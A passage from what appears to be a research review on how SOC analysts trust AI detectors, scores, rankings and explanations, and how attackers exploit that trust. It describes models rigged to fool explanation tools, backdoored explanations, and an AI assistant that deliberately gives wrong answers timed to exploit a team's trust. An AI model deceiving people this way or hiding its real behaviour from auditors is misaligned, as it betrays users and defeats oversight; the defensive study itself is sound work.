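The first dataset came from an experiment by Dutt and colleagues (2016) with 100 pairs. Some pairs had no detector, and the others had one whose reports were correct in 10%, 50% or 90% of rounds.

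| Detector | Rounds in which players defended |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 10% accurate | 46% |
| 50% accurate | 60% |
| 90% accurate | 29% |

Players whose detector was right half the time, no better than a coin toss, behaved much like players with no detector. Players with the 90% accurate detector defended mostly when it reported a threat, so they needed to defend far less often. Players with the 10% accurate detector defended more often when it reported no threat than when it reported one.

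Doing the reverse made sense, because a detector that is wrong nine times in ten is as informative as one that is right that often. But players seemed to use it less well. Attack rates were similar in all conditions, yet they defended in 46% of rounds rather than 29%. Aggarwal and colleagues then ran a similar game with 136 online participants with backgrounds in science or technology. The detector worked in only half the rounds, and people again tended to do the opposite of what the 10% accurate detector reported.

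These players didn't follow a bad detector blindly, but they had two advantages over SOC analysts. They learned the correct answer within moments, and the detector's accuracy stayed the same throughout. An analyst who wrongly closes an alert may never find out, and an attacker can leave the detector accurate on everything except the attack.

Aggarwal and colleagues tried to explain the players' choices with a model of learning from memory. Before each decision, the simulated player estimates the value V of an option, such as defending, from past outcomes:

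V = Σᵢ Pᵢ × xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the number of points a remembered outcome earned, and Pᵢ is the probability of recalling it, which is higher for recent and frequent outcomes. The player then chooses the option with the higher value. If analysts learn in a similar way, a missed attack that nobody discovers would not reduce their trust, and they might even remember it as a correct dismissal. However, the model is too unreliable to support firm conclusions, because it fitted the first dataset but accurately predicted people's choices in only one of the accuracy conditions in the second.

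Feedback also mattered in an online experiment on phishing-detection aids. The 510 participants, recruited from the general public, each classified 20 emails with help from a system that was right either 60% or 90% of the time. The system's errors were all false alarms for some participants and all misses for others. People agreed with the system less often when its errors were false alarms. When the less reliable system made only misses, they agreed with it more than its accuracy justified, but immediate feedback on their answers reduced this excess agreement.

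This indirectly supports the asymmetry in Bono's trial. A false alarm prompts people to check, which may expose the error, but they have no particular reason to look after a miss, which is the error that evasion produces. Without feedback, users can keep trusting a detector that mostly misses attacks for longer than one that mostly raises false alarms.

Saka, Vakali and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, tested advice rather than verdicts. They surveyed 489 online participants and gave each one generic tips on phishing, accurate advice about the particular email, or similar advice with occasional errors of the kind an AI system might make. Advice about the particular email helped more than generic tips, but errors in it could make people less accurate. The participants were ordinary email users, who have fewer ways to check advice than an analyst with evidence to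 consult.

### Advice from language models

A language model can give advice on almost any security question, so its users may have no accuracy figure by which to judge that advice. In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) gave security tasks to 21 master's students with backgrounds in the field. Eleven worked unaided, and ten could consult any language model they liked.

The students with language models generally did better on the easier tasks. The largest difference was on a legitimate message that looked like phishing, which 88% of them judged correctly, compared with 18% of the unaided students. Several students with language models got one of the hardest questions wrong, where the right answer was to share threat information with other organisations. Students with language models also often recommended redundancy (keeping spare systems) against threats where it offers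 little protection.

Pekaric and colleagues interpret this as a sign that language models can increase automation bias. The evidence is thin, because the groups were small convenience samples and the researchers didn't plant any errors. The students' answers also became more alike when they used a language model. That could be a problem in a SOC that relies on a second analyst to catch the first one's mistakes. If both consult the same model and an attacker has misled it, the second opinion is no longer independent.

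In a working SOC, an AI system's output can become part of the official record. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-month field study at a large university whose SOC employs mostly student analysts. Two doctoral researchers worked there as tier-1 analysts and built an AI companion that looks up the evidence for an alert and drafts a report. Experienced analysts could use it during the last four months, and in more than 90% of cases they reused its output in the report that closed the ticket.

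That rate can't show whether the analysts trusted the companion too much. If the companion was nearly always right, reusing its work was sensible, and only wrong outputs would reveal how carefully the analysts checked. The researchers didn't plant any, since the companion was handling real alerts. They tried to make checking easy by presenting the evidence in the format analysts already used, with screenshots of the pages it came from. They regard this as the main reason analysts adopted the companion.

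Analysts could also rewrite the companion's instructions to suit their habits. Banstola and colleagues report that the more analysts did this, the more comfortable they became with trusting its output. Their increased trust could be justified if the changes improved the results. But Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, describe a "customisation bias", in which people trust a system too much because they mistake its output for a reflection of their own knowledge. An analyst who wrote the companion's instructions may be slower to suspect that an attacker has influenced its answer.

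### Experts in other fields

Medicine has more experiments with qualified professionals. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. Accuracy improved overall, but about 7% of the time the experts abandoned a correct judgement after receiving wrong AI advice. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%.

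The 7% isn't comparable with the 29-point difference in Bono's trial. It measures how often wrong advice replaced a correct judgement, whereas Bono measured how often analysts missed an attack when the verdict was wrong. The pathologists had also formed an opinion of each image before seeing the AI's, while Bono's analysts saw the verdict from the start. A closer comparison comes from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, which Rosbach and colleagues cite. It found that wrong advice from clinical decision systems raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

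Because the pathologists gave percentages, the researchers could also measure partial influence. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI suggests 60% and the pathologist's final answer is 50%, the weight given to the AI's suggestion is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the pathologist's own first estimate. A forced choice between malicious and harmless does not record such partial shifts, so some of Bono's analysts may have become less suspicious without changing their answer.

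Half of the images came with a time limit. Under time pressure, pathologists didn't abandon correct judgements for wrong advice more often, but when they did, their errors were larger. They also relied on the AI more overall. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. If time pressure affects SOC analysts similarly, an attacker could make a false verdict more persuasive by flooding them with other alerts at the same time, but nobody has tested this.

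Some groups follow wrong advice less than others. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The cadets identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. The cadets' training includes AI and high-stakes decisions, but the researchers acknowledge they can't prove the training made the difference. Cadets are also students, and about 45% of those invited completed the survey.

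Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed 37 studies of people using AI systems to analyse data. Many of the studies report automation bias, while others find little or none. Studies of experts who receive a single recommendation and decide whether to accept it also disagree. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that differences between tasks explain much of the disagreement, since studies often describe their tasks poorly or test people other than the intended users. They also note that overloaded people sometimes follow the AI without question and sometimes stop using it, and that nobody knows why. A SOC therefore can't assume that its analysts would miss 46% of false "harmless" verdicts, or that their experience would protect them.

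The accuracy of the machine may be part of the explanation. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Improving a detector could therefore make analysts worse at catching its remaining mistakes. For ordinary attacks, the improvement is usually still worthwhile. Suppose an agent that missed 20% of malicious emails improved until it missed only 5%. If analysts had also missed 46% of the emails the agent missed, the rate Bono reports, about 9% of malicious emails would have got past both before the improvement. Afterwards, only 5% would, even if analysts caught none of the agent's misses. But the improvement does not stop an attacker who can always obtain a harmless verdict, and analysts' extra trust in the agent helps that attacker.

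## How scores, rankings and screen layout affect triage

The analysts in the Microsoft trial saw a plain verdict on each email. Most SOC screens show a score instead, along with other details that affect which alerts analysts open and what they decide. For the finance clerk's login, a screen might show the following:

| Element | Example | Decision it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | "High" | How urgently to deal with the alert |
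| Confidence | 30% likely to be an attack | Whether to close or escalate it |
| Rank | 480th of 1,090 | Whether to open it at all |
| Context | The clerk's usual devices, other alerts on the account | Whether the event has an ordinary cause |
| Explanation | "New country and new device" | Which evidence to check |
| Suggested action | "Close" | Whether to stop investigating |

Severity and confidence are easy to confuse. Severity is how much harm an attack would do if the alert is real, and confidence is how likely the alert is to be real. Products sometimes turn one into the other. For example, Elastic's rule turns Microsoft's confidence level for logins into a severity.

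### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often alerts with that score turn out to be real. Suppose analysts investigate 300 alerts with two different scores:

| Displayed score | Alerts | Real attacks | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 200 | 10 | 5% |

This detector ranks the two groups correctly but is overconfident. The SOC can fix the scores without retraining the detector by replacing 0.8 with 0.4 and 0.3 with 0.05. If there were many different scores, the SOC would fit a curve to past results instead. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, while isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. Neither method puts a lower-scoring alert above a higher-scoring one, so calibration doesn't change which alerts come first.

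Calibration holds only for alerts like those in the past data. If an attacker disguises 30 more attacks so that they score 0.3, that group will contain 40 real attacks among 230 alerts, or 17%. The screen will still show 5%, and the SOC will discover the error only if somebody investigates enough of those alerts.

### When to escalate

A calibrated probability doesn't settle what an analyst should do, because a missed attack usually costs more than a false alarm. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, C_miss the cost of closing a real alert and C_FA the cost of escalating a false one. Closing the alert costs p × C_miss on average, and escalating it costs (1 − p) × C_FA. Escalating is cheaper when

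p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_FA

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 10 times as bad, the threshold is 9.1%, and at 100 times it is about 1%. The 20% threshold in the Microsoft trial comes from the same formula, with a miss treated as 4 times as bad as a false alarm.

Suppose a missed attack causes a loss of 10 units and a false alarm a loss of 1, and an alert has a 30% chance of being real. The expected loss is 3 from closing the alert and 0.7 from escalating it, so the analyst should escalate. If an attacker lowers the displayed probability to 8%, the expected loss appears to be 0.8 from closing and 0.92 from escalating. The analyst therefore closes the alert, although the true expected loss from closing it is still 3.

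The attacker could get the same result by making the alert look minor. If the analyst then rates the harm of a miss at only 2, the threshold rises to 33%, and the analyst closes the alert even though the 30% shown beside it is accurate.

Score changes that don't cross the threshold don't affect this decision, so lowering an alert from 90% to 40% makes no difference if the threshold is 9.1%. A low threshold therefore gives some protection against manipulation. An attacker who wants to bring a 60% alert below 50% has to cut its odds by more than a third, from 1.5 to under 1, while getting it below 9.1% requires cutting them more than fifteenfold.

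The drawback is more false alarms. In the example queue, 90 of 1,090 alerts are real, so an alert has an 8.3% chance of being real if the analyst knows nothing else about it. If missing a real alert is ten times as bad as escalating a false one, closing the whole queue would do as much harm as 900 false alarms, while escalating it would produce 1,000. Few SOCs would accept closing everything, which suggests that they consider a miss far more than ten times as bad. But if they treated a miss as 100 times as bad, they would have to escalate nearly everything, and they don't have the staff.

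### A simulation of misread confidence

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, simulated what might happen if analysts judged confidence scores by the wrong threshold. They used UNSW-NB15, a public collection of simulated attacks and ordinary network traffic, and treated each record in its test set as an alert. They trained a logistic regression detector, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and a random forest detector, which combines many decision trees. They assigned a penalty of 10 to each miss and 1 to each false alarm.

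The study simulated analysts with three rules, one for each kind of screen. The baseline screen showed only a label, and the simulated analyst escalated alerts with an uncalibrated score of at least 0.5. The "misaligned" screen showed the uncalibrated score, and the analyst escalated alerts scoring at least 0.7. The "aligned" screen showed a calibrated score and recommended escalating alerts that scored at least 0.0909, the threshold from the formula.

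| Detector | Rule | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

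With logistic regression, the misaligned rule increased misses by 37% and cost by 34%. With the random forest, it added only 109 misses and prevented more than 4,000 false alarms, so the cost fell slightly. The aligned rule cut the cost by 83% with logistic regression and by 93% with the random forest.

The simulation tested no people. Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed that analysts who see an uncalibrated score will require at least 0.7 before escalating an alert, and they plan to test three such screens on 40 participants. The baseline and misaligned rules use the same scores, so their results differ only because of the threshold. The aligned rule changes both the threshold and the calibration, so the results can't show how much calibration helped. It also escalates uncertain alerts, those with a calibrated score between 0.45 and 0.55, but these are already far above the 0.0909 threshold.

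The data also favour a low threshold. With logistic regression, at least 59% of the alerts that the aligned rule escalated were real attacks. In a queue where only one alert in twelve is a real attack, the same threshold would produce many more false alarms for each attack it caught.

### What analysts make of a score

Analysts may not read a score as a probability. Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, watched six US Navy SOC analysts use two tools on a test network of about 1,000 addresses while a team simulated attacks. One tool rated files from 1 (harmless) to 10 (malicious) and always showed 100% confidence in its rating. One analyst found that suspicious and asked why anybody should trust the score.

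The other tool, Situ, scored how unusual network traffic was. The researchers explained the scores beforehand, but only one analyst later claimed to understand how Situ calculated them. Some analysts confused unusual activity with malicious activity. One analyst focused on scores above a certain level but dismissed events that involved little data. An intruder could exploit this habit by stealing files in small pieces.

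On average, 57% of the attacks that analysts thought they had found with Situ were harmless activity, compared with 28% for the file scanner. The tools did different jobs, so these figures don't show which kind of score is better. The attackers also chose actions that at least one of the tools should catch, and they didn't try to manipulate the scores.

### Diagrams and tables

An alert's layout can matter as well as its score. In the 2010 study *Nimble Cybersecurity Incident Management through Visualization and Defensible Recommendations*, Rasmussen, Ehrlich and colleagues compared a table of events with a diagram that showed machines as cards and the events between them as lines. Eighteen professional analysts, each with at least three years' experience, handled 24 real alerts from a commercial SOC, with a target of two minutes per alert. They assigned each alert one of 11 categories and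 one of two priorities.

The researchers counted an answer as accurate if it matched the one the SOC had recorded at the time. Analysts matched the record on 31% of alerts with the diagram and 26% with the table, a difference that falls short of the usual standard for significance (p < 0.10). In the second half of the session, the rates were 35% with the diagram and 20% with the table (p < 0.05). Those figures imply that analysts did slightly better with the table in the first half, at about 32% to 27%. They may have needed practice with an unfamiliar display, but each of these percentages is based on only about 100 answers, so chance could explain much of the reversal.

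The analysts lacked information they normally used, such as timestamps and descriptions of the detection rules, and the original record may have been wrong, so the low accuracy doesn't mean they were bad at their jobs. Still, they felt highly confident under every condition, although they matched the record less than a third of the time.

Their preferences didn't predict their performance either. They rated the table's helpfulness 3.67 and the diagram's 3.47 on a five-point scale, which isn't a significant difference, and those who liked the diagram more were neither faster nor more accurate with it. In *Results and Lessons Learned from a User Study of Display Effectiveness* (2016), Garneau, Erbacher and colleagues also found that 24 experienced network analysts preferred a table but were slightly faster, and about as accurate, with a diagram of connected machines.

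In an online survey of 81 security analysts and managers, 59 chose visual alerts over text in all three scenarios. On a scale from 18 to 126 covering usefulness, ease of use and similar qualities, they rated the alerts about 8 points higher on average than people who chose text at least once (p = 0.046). The survey didn't measure whether either format led to better decisions.

### Explanation styles

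In the same experiment, Rasmussen and colleagues tested suggestions that software had drawn from similar past alerts. Some came with a justification that highlighted the features the past and current alerts shared. Analysts rated these suggestions as more helpful than those without a justification (3.67 compared with 3.06), but justifications took longer to read, and they improved accuracy only with the diagram and reduced it with the table. Half of the suggestion lists contained no correct answer, but the researchers don't report the results for those lists separately, so the experiment doesn't show how analysts cope with bad advice.

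Each suggestion also had a match score, which analysts found hard to interpret. The score measured how similar two alerts were, but the analysts wanted to know how often such suggestions had been right.

A newer experiment compares styles of explanation directly. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, recruited 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each participant judged 16 simulated alerts with an AI system's recommendation, four in each style:

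- confidence: a bar showing how likely the AI considered its answer
- written reason: two or three sentences of justification
- counterfactual: what would have changed the recommendation, such as a source address that wasn't on a list of known threats
- hybrid: a confidence bar, with a written reason that participants could open

| | Confidence | Written reason | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
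| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Self-rated trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first judgement | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The hybrid and counterfactual styles were both significantly more accurate than either of the other two, but the four-point difference between those two wasn't significant. Written reasons were the quickest to use, and Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

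A gain of 17 percentage points from changing the explanation style is large, but it is based on 96 decisions per style. No group worked without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether any style is better than none. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, also doesn't say how often the AI's recommendations were right. Participants might have done well with hybrid explanations because they followed good advice more often or because they spotted bad advice. Only spotting bad advice would help against an attacker. Similarly, the trust score, which Rajhans calls "trust calibration", measures how much participants said they trusted the system, not whether it deserved that trust. All the explanations were honest, so the results don't carry over to explanations that an attacker has shaped.

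### Risk-based alerting

A SOC that can't review every alert needs good ranking more than a good threshold. Sorting alerts by severity is the simplest method, but it treats each alert in isolation. Risk-based alerting adds up weak signals for each user or device. Suppose the clerk's unusual login adds 20 points, a new rule that forwards mail adds 30 and a large download adds 25. None would justify a review alone, but together they total 75, which passes a threshold of 70. The method needs no training data, and SOCs that use it have reported reductions in alerts ranging from 80% to 800-fold, though not from controlled tests.

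Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, carried out what they describe as the first systematic evaluation. They replaced the threshold with a ranking, so that analysts could start with the riskiest alert and continue until they ran out of time. Each alert gets five scores between 0 and 1, which rise with:

- the severity of the rule that raised it
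- the number of alerts on the same device at around the same time
- the number of different rules involved in those alerts
- the rarity of this type of alert
- the irregularity of its timing, since scheduled tasks tend to repeat

The overall risk is a weighted average of the five factors. The number of different rules gets the most weight, averaging 44%, and severity gets only 12%.

The researchers tested this on eight sets of alerts from four test networks and one company. To avoid choosing weights that happened to suit a particular set, they ranked each set using the average of the best weights for the other seven. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. Risk-based ranking averaged 0.92, compared with 0.72 for sorting by severity.

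In one set, 44 of 9,186 alerts were real. An analyst who read only the top tenth would have found 43 of them with risk-based ranking and about 29 with severity ranking. In another set, where 51 of 1,819 alerts were real, the analyst would have found 50 with risk-based ranking and about 8 with severity ranking. Even with risk-based ranking, about 95% of the alerts in the top tenth of the first set were false.

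The method scores each alert using alerts from both before and after it, so counting different rules over an hour delays the score by half an hour. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, the average AUROC fell to 0.75, little better than severity. Only the company's data contained real everyday activity, and the attack in it was simulated. The study didn't test the ranking with analysts, so it can't show whether they would trust it or feel less fatigued.

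Each of the five risk scores is scaled to average about 0.5, even where only one alert in 200 is real, so the scores shouldn't be read as probabilities. An analyst who compared them with the 9.1% threshold would escalate far too many alerts.

### How a small change leaves an alert unread

Ranking creates a second cutoff that an attacker can push an alert below, set by how many alerts analysts have time to read. Suppose the SOC has 1,090 alerts, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and reads the top 500. Lowering the score of the 480th alert by 0.02 moves it down about 22 places, to roughly 502nd, so nobody opens it. An analyst who did open it might hardly notice the difference in score.

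If the SOC sorts by severity, alerts move through the queue in bigger jumps. With 300 high, 500 medium and 290 low alerts, analysts will read every high alert, 40% of the medium ones and none of the low ones. Lowering the clerk's login from high to medium would give it a 60% chance of going unread. Position may also affect how carefully analysts judge the alerts they open, as queue order might have done in the Microsoft trial.

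Uetz and colleagues suggest that an attacker could lower a risk-based score by leaving long gaps between steps, so that few alerts fall close together. If this cut the part of an alert's score based on different rules from 0.9 to 0.4, the overall score would fall by 0.22 at the average weight. In the evenly spread queue, the alert would drop from 300th place to about 540th. The researchers point out that lowering the score this way is harder because a single step often triggers several rules at once.

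An attacker could also trigger other alerts, or feints, that outrank the real one. Feints can be more effective when analysts rank alerts by risk, although Uetz and colleagues argue that they work equally well without risk-based alerting. If analysts read 500 alerts chosen at random, adding 200 feints reduces the chance that they read a particular alert from 46% to 39%. If they instead read the 500 highest-ranked alerts, adding just over 200 feints that outrank the alert in 300th place ensures that they never reach it. However, the attacker has to know what scores highly, and a cluster of high-risk alerts may prompt a wider investigation.

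A slow attack can still produce high-ranking alerts. The attack behind the 51 real alerts lasted eight days, and 50 of those alerts ranked in the top tenth. But Uetz and colleagues didn't test an attacker who was trying to avoid a high risk score.

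## Misleading explanations and the timing of attacks on trust

An alert's score and rank affect whether an analyst opens it, and its explanation affects what the analyst checks next. An attacker can therefore mislead the analyst by changing only the explanation, even when the detector is right to raise the alert. Suppose the finance clerk's login raises an alert mainly because somebody has set up a rule that forwards the clerk's mail to an outside address. If the attacker changes the stated reason to "new country", the analyst may look at the clerk's calendar, find a business trip and close the alert.

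### How software estimates which features mattered

Many detectors are too complex for anyone to see directly why they gave an event a particular score, so separate software estimates what influenced it. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, submit altered copies of the event to the detector and measure how the score changes. For example, if replacing the new country with the clerk's usual one cuts the score from 0.8 to 0.3, but replacing the new laptop with a familiar one cuts it only to 0.7, the country contributed more to the score.

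Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe what the two methods have in common. Both create many altered copies and fit a simple linear model g to the detector's answers, choosing the g that minimises

Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f(x′) is the detector's score for an altered copy x′, π gives more weight to copies that closely resemble the original event, and Ω penalises complicated explanations. The weights in g are the explanation. LIME sets π and Ω by rules of thumb, while SHAP derives them from game theory.

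The altered copies often look unlike any real event, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. Slack and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the copies and used it to combine two models:

- if the input looks real, answer with the true model f
- if it looks like an altered copy, answer with an innocent-looking model ψ

Slack and colleagues tested this on data about criminal defendants, local crime rates and loan applicants. They report that LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important, even though the true models decided purely by those features. To do the same to a security detector, an attacker would have to supply or replace the model, which an intruder who controls only a login couldn't do.

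### Manipulated explanations in security detectors

Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, attacked an Android malware classifier through a backdoor. When malware carries the trigger, the classifier calls it harmless and the explanation highlights harmless features, whatever malicious ones the app contains. The attacker achieves both by training the model on a combined loss:

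loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × difference from the desired explanation

The setting λ determines how much the explanation counts. For apps without the trigger, the desired explanation is the original one, so the model should look normal in everyday use.

An attacker can also use the same method to change only the explanation, or to change the verdict and keep the original explanation. Noppel and colleagues point out that the second option would be pointless for malware, because the analyst would see a harmless verdict supported by malicious features. All these versions assume that the attacker controls the model's training. Noppel and colleagues also describe earlier work by Dombrowski and colleagues, who changed only the input and produced an explanation of their choice while keeping the prediction nearly the same. An attacker who did this with malware or network traffic would also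 have to keep the altered file or traffic working, as in evasion.

One defence is to test the detector only on altered copies that could exist. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, note that explanation software can test a detector on impossible traffic, such as a non-TCP connection with TCP-only flags. Two detectors that agree on all possible traffic can therefore get different explanations. They prove that this can't happen if the software uses only traffic that obeys a fixed set of rules and the detectors agree on all such traffic. A rigged detector might still recognise copies that obey the rules but look unlike real traffic.

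Their results also show that a consistent explanation isn't necessarily reliable. In six of 12 combinations of detector and dataset, standard LIME chose the same top features every time it ran. In those six cases, a version restricted to rule-abiding traffic gave lists with an average overlap of 0.575, where 1 means identical. That version also samples the copies differently, so the restriction may not explain the whole change.

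Explanations were also poor at revealing what an attacker had altered. When El-Mahmoud and colleagues made small changes to traffic records, standard LIME ranked an altered feature first 6% of the time and in the top three 20% of the time. The restricted version did so 15% and 38% of the time. An analyst who relied on either version to find the tampering would usually look at features that had not been changed.

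Even without an attack, different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same verdict. *Extending XReason* (2025) compared SHAP and LIME with a formal method that finds a minimal set of features responsible for a verdict. On network-intrusion data, the average rank correlation with the formal method was 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no relationship. The comparison treats the formal method as correct, so it can't by itself show that SHAP and LIME are wrong. But because explanations can differ this much without an attack, an analyst can't treat an odd one as a sign of manipulation.

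Researchers rarely test how people use these explanations. In *SoK*, a review of explainable machine learning in security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) found that only 14% of the work they covered included a user study. Those studies had a median of eight participants.

### Persuasive text from language models

A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any answer, right or wrong. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested how far people trust such reasons. The 205 participants came from a US university and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants saw 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. Thirty of the answers were wrong. The questions came from a general test of academic and professional knowledge and were not about security alerts.

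The researchers varied the explanations in four ways:

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Plain statement, counterfactual, important features, analogy, step-by-step, stated uncertainty, reframing |
| Evidence | The model's own say-so, citations and statistics, equations and proofs |
| Style | Neutral, flattering, empathetic |
| Presentation | Plain text, visual emphasis |

They define the trust miscalibration gap for a question q and a combination of options s as

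ΔT(q, s) = average trust in the wrong answer with a misleading explanation − average trust in the correct answer with an honest one

A gap of zero means people trust the wrong answer as much as the right one, and a positive gap means they trust the wrong answer more.

| | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Relied on their own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
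| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the difference isn't statistically significant. It covers the roughly 65% of responses in which people said the explanation was the reason for their rating. But someone who spotted an error would probably have credited their own knowledge instead, so this row leaves out many who noticed. Across all responses, people trusted wrong answers about 0.4 points less than correct ones, but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers 0.2 points more.

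The experiment can't show how much of this trust came from persuasion, because nobody saw the wrong answers without an explanation and people may be unable to judge a hard medical question whatever text comes with it. The comparison between types of explanation is more informative. Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone generally worked better than flattery or empathy. The most effective combination used step-by-step reasoning, citations, a neutral tone and visual emphasis, with a gap of +0.91. But the 126 combinations averaged only about 49 ratings of wrong answers each, so chance could account for much of the top result.

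Younger and less educated people distinguished less between right and wrong answers. The gap in trust was −0.14 for participants aged 18 to 24 and −1.07 for those 65 or older, although the oldest group was small. It was −0.19 for people without a degree and −0.56 for those with a bachelor's degree. When grouped by initial trust in AI, people with strong trust showed the largest drop when the answer was wrong, 1.17 points, but they still trusted wrong answers more than the other groups did. The analysis treats each person's 40 ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

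A SOC can't use these figures to predict how many alerts its analysts would wrongly close, because participants rated their trust without having to act on it and had no logs to consult. An analyst who knows the organisation may be more like the participants who relied on their own knowledge. The attacker in the study also controlled the whole explanation, while a real intruder may control only a file name or a message that the language model summarises.

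The general pattern is more likely to carry over, because an analyst who can't check a claim has to judge it mostly by how it is presented. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, observed something similar in a simulated SOC, where participants were more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation when its wording was assertive. Even some participants who had been sceptical of the system did so. The participants were familiar with technical systems, but not all were professional analysts.

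### How trust changes with experience

An explanation can win an analyst's trust for one alert, but the analyst also remembers how the system did on earlier ones. Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, adapted a model by Guo and Yang that treats trust as an estimate based on past successes and failures. On average,

trust = (1 + w_s·n_s) / (2 + w_s·n_s + w_f·n_f)

where n_s and n_f are the numbers of successes and failures a person has seen, and w_s and w_f are how heavily each one counts.

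Suppose one failure counts as much as three successes (w_s = 1, w_f = 3). After eight correct verdicts, an analyst's trust is 9/10, or 0.90. One visible error lowers it to 9/13, or 0.69, and trust then takes 27 correct verdicts to return to 0.90. But if the analyst closes a real attack as harmless and never discovers the error, the verdict counts as a success and trust rises from 0.90 to 0.91.

### Why more attacks can achieve less

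Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, used a different model to study when an attacker should strike. After each task, the person updates their reliance on the AI:

new reliance = α × old reliance + (1 − α) × score for the latest result

The setting α determines how slowly reliance changes. The person follows the AI as long as reliance is at or above a threshold. Below it, they decide for themselves, and the attack has no effect on that task.

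For example, suppose reliance starts at 0.8, the threshold is 0.7 and α is 0.8. The person gives an honest result a score of 0.9 and an attacked one a score of 0.2, even when they aren't relying on the AI. Over ten tasks, the rule gives these results:

| Tasks attacked | Number of attacks | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 | 5 | 2 |
| All ten | 10 | 1 |

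The first attack lowers reliance to 0.68, so the person decides the second task alone. If the attacker leaves that task alone, reliance recovers to 0.72 and the person starts following the AI again. If the attacker also attacks the second task, reliance falls to 0.58 and the person works alone until the sixth task.

Fan and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of ten tasks, with an AI that was right 80% of the time and a person who was right 90% of the time. Two attacks did the most damage, and adding more did not increase it. Two attacks worked best when one came at the beginning and the other at the end, and worst when they were consecutive.

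The simulation involved no people, and the best number of attacks depends on how fast reliance recovers. In the worked example above, four attacks would all succeed if they came on tasks 1, 3, 6 and 9. The simulation also assumes that the attacker knows exactly how the person's reliance changes and that the person gets some sign of each error straight away. Analysts may learn of a missed attack months later or never, so an attacker might not need to wait between attacks.

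### An experiment with a lying assistant

Musaffar and colleagues tested an attacker that adapts to people's trust. They put 75 university students in teams of three, and each team answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. After seeing everyone's answers, the students discussed them and divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, and then learned the correct answer.

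For the first ten rounds, the assistant gave the right answer 75% of the time. For the other 15, it used a model of how the team's trust would change to choose when to give a wrong answer on purpose. When it did, it repeated the answer of the student with the best record so far if that student was also wrong, so the wrong answer had a trusted teammate's support.

One version of the attacker used the formula for trust given above, and the other used a neural network trained on how people had behaved in the game.

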